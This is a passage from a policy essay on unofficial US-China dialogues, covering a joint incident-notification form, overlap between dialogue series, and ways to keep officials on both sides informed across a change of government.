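The schedule is tight but plausible, since the two defence ministries took ten months to add rules for aircraft to their 2014 memorandum. The greater risk is that Beijing could suspend the working group for political reasons before it considers the draft. If that happened, each navy could adopt the notice for its own duty office and pass a copy to the other through its defence attaché. This would be less reliable than a joint procedure, but an officer under stress would at least recognise the form.

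In month 11, somebody should also send the draft to the officials who run the SI Dialogue. Otherwise their AI incident channel might adopt a different form for the same event, and a controller dealing with a runaway boat would have to choose which form to use.

### When the formats get in each other's way

One problem with running several formats at once is duplication. Founders Pledge's *Theories of change for track II diplomacy* lists $100,000 for the Brookings AI dialogue, €115,000 for a session on AI and biological risks with other hosts, and $200,000 for US-China talks on nuclear risk. It also lists two series that include Russians. These talks cover different subjects but may compete for the same few Chinese experts who speak good English and can get permission to travel. If two groups each draft an incident form, an official may not know which form has support in the other country.

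Hosts can reduce this problem by exchanging agendas and agreeing which group will draft a text and which will then review it. Merging all the talks would go too far, because a second series is valuable if the first loses its funding or its participants fall out.

Participants in unofficial talks can also contradict their own government. A retired general may hint that the Pentagon would accept a minimum distance around warships while its officials are telling Beijing that it would not. The Chinese side then has to guess whether he is mistaken or carrying a secret offer. Participants should say whether they are giving an opinion or passing on a message, and officials should confirm any real offer through their own channel.

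Even honest discussion can look like an attempt to go behind a government's back. Kaye describes unofficial talks on nuclear issues that Egypt sponsored among Egyptians, Israelis and Jordanians. Israeli officials suspected Egypt of trying to divide Israel's academics from their government. According to a source she cites, the officials objected so strongly that they tried to persuade Washington to stop paying for the meetings. An organiser who briefs only one government risks raising the same suspicion, so both governments should receive the same paper at about the same time.

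Officials may avoid a decision by asking experts for another study when they already have enough information to make it. They can also point to an unofficial dialogue as proof that they are talking to the other side, while refusing to meet the other side themselves. Experts find it hard to refuse these roles, because they enjoy being consulted and their funders like official interest. Before accepting a question, experts should ask what the official will do with the answer and by when. If officials request a second study of the same question, experts should decline it and say so in their report.

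A change of government can cut unofficial talks off from officials entirely, even when the meetings continue. When the official AI talks lapsed in 2025, participants whose contacts had all worked for Biden lost much of their access. Organisers should therefore invite people close to the opposition before an election. In an example from Kaye, an Israeli associated with the Likud party used contacts from unofficial talks to arrange meetings between Jordanian officials and Benjamin Netanyahu before he first became prime minister.

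Career officials and serving officers often stay when political appointees leave, so they should also receive copies of the drafts. Each host should keep a short file with the current text, the names of the offices that have seen it and the objections they raised. The file should also include ideas that failed, so that a new official does not spend time proposing, for example, a painted warning symbol that both navies have already rejected.
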